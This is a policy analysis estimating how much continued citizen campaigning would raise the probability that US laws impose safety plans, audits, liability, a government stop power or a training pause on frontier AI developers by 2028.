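The figures in the table are judgments of how likely it is that a US federal or state law in force on December 31, 2028 will impose each requirement on the largest AI developers. "Without" means that organized citizens stop campaigning on frontier AI at the start of 2027, while companies, their employees, experts and officials carry on as before. "With" means that campaigning continues and grows at roughly its recent pace. Advocacy groups such as Encode count as citizens, but Amodei and the employees who signed the letter do not.

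The estimates assume a 30% chance that, before mid-2028, the public blames a frontier model for a disaster that kills dozens of people or causes billions of dollars in damage. Each cell shows the estimated chance without citizen pressure, then with it.

| Requirement | If no disaster (70%) | If a disaster (30%) | Overall | Points added | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | 90% → 95% | 96% → 98% | 92% → 96% | 4 | 1–8 |
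| Annual independent audits | 74% → 81% | 88% → 94% | 78% → 85% | 7 | 3–14 |
| Liability for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophe | 4% → 9% | 18% → 35% | 8% → 17% | 9 | 3–18 |
| Government power to stop a model | 11% → 16% | 37% → 50% | 19% → 26% | 7 | 2–15 |
| General pause on training more capable models | 0.2% → 0.5% | 2% → 5% | 0.7% → 1.9% | 1 | 0–4 |

For liability, assuming a 30% chance of a disaster, the chance without pressure is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 18%, or 8.2%. With pressure it is 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 35%, or 16.8%, so pressure adds 8.6 points. It would add about 6 points if the chance of a disaster were 10%, and about 12 if it were 60%. The five effects add up to 28 points, so two more years of campaigning would win or save about 0.3 of a requirement on average.

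**Safety plans and incident reports** gain little from more public pressure because California already requires them, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Advocacy groups had their largest effect earlier, when they helped pass SB 53. Their remaining work is mostly to oppose a federal law that would override state laws without replacing them. If Congress revives such a proposal, pressure could add more than 8 points, since opponents may have cut the chance of the 2025 ban by 35 points. If companies instead agree to a federal reporting standard, the requirement will survive without much public pressure.

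Independent audits are less secure, because only Illinois requires them. A campaign could decide whether they survive the last stage of bargaining, when California dropped them. The estimate of citizens' influence would rise if companies tried to get the Illinois audits repealed, or if a second large state came close to adopting them. It would fall if Congress required audits with the companies' support, because citizens would then be adding little to a rule that was coming anyway.

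Citizens could make the most difference on **liability**, because legislators usually give it up in negotiations and it has little chance without public pressure. Liability here means a specific legal duty to prevent catastrophe, like the one in SB 1047, rather than the ordinary negligence law under which people can already sue. A California ballot initiative in 2028 could roughly double the estimate, because it would let voters bypass the governor. A federal law barring states from imposing such a duty would bring the estimate close to zero.

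**Government power to stop a model** has a better chance of becoming law even without public pressure, because Amodei and members of both parties have proposed versions of it. Trump can veto a federal law until January 2029, which is after the deadline, so the most likely routes are a state law or a bipartisan deal after a disaster. Public pressure would matter most in the weeks after an incident, when legislators would be choosing whether to open an inquiry or create a new power. The estimate would rise if governors or congressional leaders promised such a power in advance. If executives pushed the bill through, the law would be more likely but citizens would have contributed less.

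**A general pause** would need the support of Congress and the president, and probably an agreement with China, within two years. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states. It helped move Reagan toward treaties that reduced nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the full freeze it asked for. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people. A disaster followed by serious talks between the United States and China would raise the estimate toward 4 points, while evidence that China was pulling ahead would lower it to almost nothing. Campaigning for a pause may still help the other four requirements by making them look moderate to legislators who want to respond to public fear without stopping development.
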